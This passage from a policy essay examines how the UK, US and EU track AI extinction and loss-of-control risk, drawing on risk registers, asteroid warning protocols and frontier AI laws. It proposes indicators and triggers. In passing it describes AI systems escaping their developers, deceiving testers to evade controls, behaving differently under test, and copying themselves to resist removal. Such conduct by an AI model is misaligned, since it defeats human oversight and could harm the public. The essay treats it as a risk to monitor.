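Likelihood is the chance that the scenario occurs within five years, or within two years for deliberate attacks, because malicious threats change faster. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy, security and the environment. A pandemic in which an unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Outside experts challenge the assessments. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for an earlier edition describes one group that looked only at how the scenarios would affect vulnerable people.

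The likelihood scale gives every risk below 0.2%, or 1 in 500, the same score of 1, and extinction from AI might well be one of them. Spread evenly over the years, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 0.02% per five years, and the AI experts' 3% comes to about 0.19%. Both would score 1. Evan Hubinger's 10% within a decade would come to about 5%, on the border between 3 and 4. Extinction would score 5 for impact, the same as a national power cut.

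The rule about worst cases matters more than either score, because it excludes extinction before anyone scores it. The rule leaves out highly unlikely extremes, and extinction is the extreme version of several dangers, including pandemics. Officials have a good reason for the rule, since hospitals can't prepare for every imaginable plague.

AI has no separate entry on this matrix. The register covers acute risks. *Climate Change* (Jarvis 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, defines these as discrete events that need an emergency response and are likely to occur within two to five years. The guide classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Officials must still show how chronic risks make acute ones worse. The guide's example is cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. IBTimes UK's *UK Warns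 AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* reports that the 2026 edition added seven risks, including attacks on water infrastructure, police communications and national data systems.

The UK government covers chronic risks separately, in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which lists 26 of them. Its four pages on AI are mostly about present harms. They cover biased decisions, privacy, fraud, child sexual abuse material, disinformation, lost jobs and the possibility that someone will use AI to design a bioweapon. The analysis also warns that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but it doesn't mention loss of control or extinction.

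In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control. The minister replied that the technology department keeps a separate AI risk register, which covers "the full spectrum of AI risks" and includes loss-of-control scenarios (*Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis 2026). The minister gave no scores for these scenarios.

British officials track the risk, but the public can't see how they rank it. The chronic label suits slow changes such as job losses, but it fits loss of control less well, because an AI system could escape its operators over a weekend. The Hugging Face breach, in the same month as the new register, was a single event that called for an emergency response.

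### What asteroid monitoring shows

Asteroids are the best precedent for an extinction-level danger that governments have watched for decades without putting it first. In 1998, at the urging of Congress, NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which are large enough to cause a global disaster. It reached that goal in a little over ten years. In the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005, Congress directed NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. By that deadline, NASA had found fewer than half.

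A shortage of money explains part of the delay. NASA's inspector general reported in 2014 that the programme's annual budget had risen from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million, and that a single executive managed a loose collection of projects. NASA opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. For 2024 it asked Congress for about $250 million, most of it to build a space telescope for finding asteroids.

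The warning procedure has numerical triggers, which space agencies and observatories agreed in advance. Telescopes around the world send their sightings to one clearing house, and separate teams in the United States and Europe calculate the chance of a collision. The steps are:

1. If an object more than 10 metres wide has a chance above 1% of hitting the Earth, the International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning.
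2. If the object is more than 50 metres wide and could hit within 50 years, a second group of space agencies starts to plan missions to deflect it.
3. If the chance exceeds 10%, the object is more than 20 metres wide and the impact could come within 20 years, governments should plan for it on the ground.

Astronomers used the procedure in January 2025 for 2024 YR4, an asteroid they had discovered a month earlier. Its estimated chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 had passed the 1% threshold, so the network issued a warning. More telescopes then followed the asteroid, and the estimate rose to about 3% in mid-February before better measurements reduced it almost to zero by the end of the month. Because the procedure was already in place, nobody had to decide in a panic how seriously to take a 3% chance.

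NASA has also tested a way to deflect asteroids. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no danger, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. In the earlier formula, the test raised $f$, the fraction of the risk that attention can remove, because astronomers who find a threatening asteroid early now have a method that has worked once.

The comparison between asteroids and AI fails in several ways. An asteroid follows known physics, so each new observation improves the estimate of its path, but researchers can't calculate what an AI system will be like in 2032 by observing it today. Astronomers can also finish much of their work, because finding nearly all the large asteroids and calculating their paths reduces the remaining danger, whereas every new AI model has to be tested afresh. Finally, companies earn money by making AI more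 capable, an incentive that has no equivalent for asteroids.

Access is another difference, and perhaps the most important one for a government. Astronomers can point a telescope at the sky without anyone's permission, but AI testers generally need a company's cooperation. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, the *Financial Times* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both statements can be true, and together they show that the institute's access depends on companies' decisions.

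The institutional design does carry over to AI: a permanent office, public data, and thresholds that officials set in advance. AI has no equivalent of the 1% trigger because nobody can measure the probability, so a trigger for AI would have to be based on events that testers can observe.

### The American law on global catastrophes

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of that year's defence bill. The act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, a narrower definition than usual. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess such risks over the next 30 years and to repeat the assessment every ten years. The agency must also add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to the federal government's emergency plans and test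 that strategy in an exercise.

The US Department of Homeland Security gave its assessment of global catastrophic risk to a research centre that RAND runs for it, and RAND published the assessment in 2024. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND found that global catastrophic risk had been increasing overall and would probably keep increasing over the next decade. It expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay constant or fall, but human activity appeared to be raising the other risks. The researchers were too uncertain about AI to say with any confidence how much its risk was changing.

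That last result doesn't help an official who wants a ranking, but it is a good reason to reassess the risk soon. The act's ten-year cycle suits supervolcanoes but is far too slow for AI. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in under five. At the faster rate, that length would increase more than twelvefold even in the 18 months between Britain's two latest registers.

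RAND's mailing about the assessment quotes its authors as saying that "only continued attention, inquiry, and action" can protect civilisation. The act provides for such an inquiry once a decade, but it doesn't create an office to monitor AI in the years between.

### What AI laws count as a catastrophe

Newer laws put duties on the companies that build the most capable models. Three of them use different thresholds for the harm they are meant to prevent:

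| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | "Systemic risk", with no fixed number of deaths | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Close to California's, after amendments |
| Loss of control | Named in the code of practice | Named in the law | Named, in terms close to California's |
| What developers report | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
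| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A single death can count as a serious incident. Companies may sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

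California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The law counts a catastrophe if a model causes it by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's legislature first set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments brought the text closer to California's.

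None of these laws mentions extinction, but they don't need to, because a company that must report an incident threatening 50 people must also report one threatening everybody. The low threshold also helps with monitoring, because officials can learn from small failures.

SB 53's definition of an incident is a bigger problem. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face breach apparently injured nobody. The breach could still qualify under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer could dispute whether those conditions were met until after the 15-day reporting deadline. A law meant to give early warning should require a report whenever a model gets out of a test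 environment, whether or not it hurts anyone.

A government that receives a report may also lack the power to act on it. In an April 2026 opinion column in The Progressive, a university student complained that the California and New York measures provide for oversight but not for a crisis, and that no government body could shut down a dangerous system. That is broadly right about the two states. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Those powers concern models that a company has put on the market, so they would be less effective against a model that the company uses only in its own laboratory.

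The state laws may not last. The column notes that the Trump administration's March 2026 policy framework urged Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so without replacing them, no US law would require developers to report such incidents.

All three places regulate present harms, and most of these rules came earlier. The European law has banned practices such as social scoring since February 2025. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. California applied its employment discrimination rules to automated decisions in October 2025. Since January 2026, it has also required makers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

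The European Union has postponed its rules on AI in hiring, credit and public benefits to December 2027 and August 2028, the *National Law Review* reported in July 2026. These rules were the centre of the original law. The duties on the most capable models went ahead. This sequence gives the distraction argument only weak support, because the official reasons for the delay were missing technical standards and the cost to business, and the same reform added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

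### From Bletchley Park to Manchester

British ministers' attention to AI has risen, fallen and risen again since 2023. AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in August 2023. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, said the register "barely mentioned" AI and asked the prime minister to set up a National Security Council committee to track it, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security* reports that the government had already promised a central office to identify and monitor AI risks.

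At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic" harm from advanced AI, and Britain set up its AI Safety Institute. Later summits gave more time to economic opportunity. In February 2025 Britain renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain was open about this choice, which was reasonable if other regulators had the staff to deal with bias, but the announcement didn't establish that they did.

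By December 2025, more than 100 UK parliamentarians were asking for binding rules on AI. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister, wanted "tripwires" that would force developers to test powerful models and fit them with off switches. The technology department answered that existing regulators already covered AI. AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Andy Burnham when he became prime minister in July 2026, according to the *Financial Times*, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

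Jacob Coxon then resigned in September. Burnham had already given the AI safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, and told Parliament that this had "lifted the level of the conversation". Jones, by then a former minister, called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

That month, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States also announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, Axios reported, with a further exchange due by November. China welcomed the talks but later used a plainer name for them. A channel between the two largest AI powers could be valuable in an emergency, when either government might mistake an escaped AI system for an attack by the other.

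Four days later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to manage their own risks through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It does not give the government the right to inspect a model or to learn of an incident by a fixed deadline.

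In late November a cyberattack disabled some services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. Over the same days the AI Security Institute briefed him in writing, and on 30 November it published its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham told MPs the institute believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

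Burnham responded by creating a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Jones had asked for something similar three years earlier. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would have four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents quickly, independent experts can check their work, and AI stays out of the hands of bad actors. The government also announced £500 million for testing advanced models, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much will go to each.

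The risk register had little to do with this change, since AI was still a chronic risk with no score when Burnham took up the issue. The institute's letter and an attack that affected people who depend on benefits mattered more. The institute had something to tell ministers when they asked because it had kept measuring what AI systems could do through the years when they were interested in other things. This is some of the best practical evidence for paying continuous attention to the risk. The episode also shows how fragile political attention is. *The Week* observes that, judging by Burnham's first four months, his timeline could shift dramatically.

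The institute's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget and about a twenty-fifth of what NASA requested for asteroids. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In October, Gizmodo reported, he appointed Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

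### What emergency plans lack

Somani and colleagues examined how ready governments and companies were for a loss of control, and found gaps at every stage.

Governments had no shared definition of the problem, and experts disagreed about which abilities would make it possible and which warning signs were best. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests, with few independent checks, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Once a company releases a model openly, anyone can alter it without supervision.

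Nobody had decided when an incident becomes an emergency, either. The companies' safety frameworks took different approaches to raising the alarm, and none set a clear threshold for an emergency response. Astronomers have a numerical threshold for this, but an official who learns that a model is running on computers its developer doesn't control has none, and might spend the hours when action would help most finding out whom to call.

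Containment may also fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices, according to Somani and colleagues. They write that firewalls and malware detection are necessary but may not be enough. They recommend mandatory reporting, whistleblower protection, tracking of computing resources and regular exercises. California has since introduced reporting duties and whistleblower protection. Governments have done less about exercises for loss of control, though these would be cheaper than either of those measures.

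Britain has good opportunities to fill these gaps. In 2027 ministers and hundreds of officials will take part in Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, the country's largest home defence exercise in decades, and the Cabinet Office is updating its classified emergency plans, the "War Books", for the first time since 2004. Adding a scenario in which an AI system escapes its developer would take little extra work. The UK government (2026) has also asked for views on its review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the legal framework for emergencies. The act lets ministers make temporary regulations in a crisis. They could probably use these to close a data centre in Britain, but the regulations wouldn't apply to one abroad.

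A House of Lords committee found in November 2026 that British plans mostly deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power failure or a cyberattack, rather than several that develop together, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks*. The committee asked for a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience. Loss of control over an AI system is a good example of how several emergencies could develop together, because a system that spread through shared software could disrupt banks, power and communications at once.

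Officials may get plenty of practice handling smaller AI failures. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND publication, argues that policy has concentrated on two extremes, abundance and extinction, and neglected the many possible futures in between. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, however good the safety devices. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life. Most would be far less serious than a national catastrophe, but together they could cancel much of AI's benefit. In a survey he cites, only one in five companies already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

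He recommends resilience because it would help a country compete, which may persuade governments that dislike talk of safety. Frequent small accidents can help in managing extinction risk, because a team that handles a dozen minor AI escapes will learn whom to call and which switches work. But the team may also come to treat escapes as routine, as NASA's managers did with damaged seals before *Challenger*.

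### A minimum for standing attention

A government that wants to watch extinction risk, without putting it first, needs five things. No government has all of them:

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible office | AI Security Institute, and a Cabinet committee since November 2026 | Small testing centre; a ten-yearly assessment by Homeland Security | AI Office |
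| Indicators | The institute's own measurements | The centre's tests | Mostly developers' assessments |
| Reporting duty on AI developers | None in law | None federally; California, and New York from January 2027 | Yes |
| Emergency plan | General powers, with no public plan for loss of control | General plans for catastrophic incidents | Power to restrict or recall models on the market |
| Trigger for reconsidering priority | None published | None published | Partial, through expert alerts |

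The responsible office needs technical staff, a budget that outlasts any one minister, and a named official who must respond to its warnings. Britain comes closest to meeting these requirements. Burnham's committee gives the institute's findings a route to the top of government, but it exists because he wants it and could end when he leaves office. A law requiring the institute to report to Parliament every year would last longer. The committee's remit also includes promoting AI's opportunities, so one member's only duty should be to press the warnings.

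Indicators should be few, public and measured the same way each time. The institute's figure for the length of tasks AI can complete alone is a good start. The office could add how often models deceive testers, whether they can copy themselves to other computers and keep running there, and how much of a developer's research AI does without people. It could draw others from RAND's four conditions for extinction. A government could update the list every three months for the cost of a few analysts.

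Reporting duties should cover near misses as well as injuries, and should set a deadline in hours for reporting a model that is still outside its developer's control. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If a water company had a day to report that an AI system had broken in, it would be odd for the system's developer to have no deadline.

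The emergency plan has to name who decides, how they reach the developer and the owners of the data centres, and which foreign governments they call. It should also list what must keep running if officials disconnect a widely used model, because hospitals and banks may depend on it. Officials should rehearse the plan once a year.

The trigger is the part that governments have neglected most. In Europe, a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a model that it suspects of posing a serious risk, and the office can then investigate. That is useful, but it concerns one model at a time. A trigger for priority would oblige ministers to reconsider how much the whole danger deserves. It could consist of events such as these:

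- Independent testers show that a model can copy itself to outside computers and resist removal.
- A developer loses control of a model for more than 24 hours.
- An AI system does most of the work of designing its successor, and its developer can't explain how the successor differs.

After any of these events, the responsible minister would have 30 days to tell Parliament whether extinction risk should receive more money, and to give reasons either way. Astronomers' experience with the asteroid 2024 YR4 suggests that the rule should also shrink the office if several years pass without such an event and its indicators level off.
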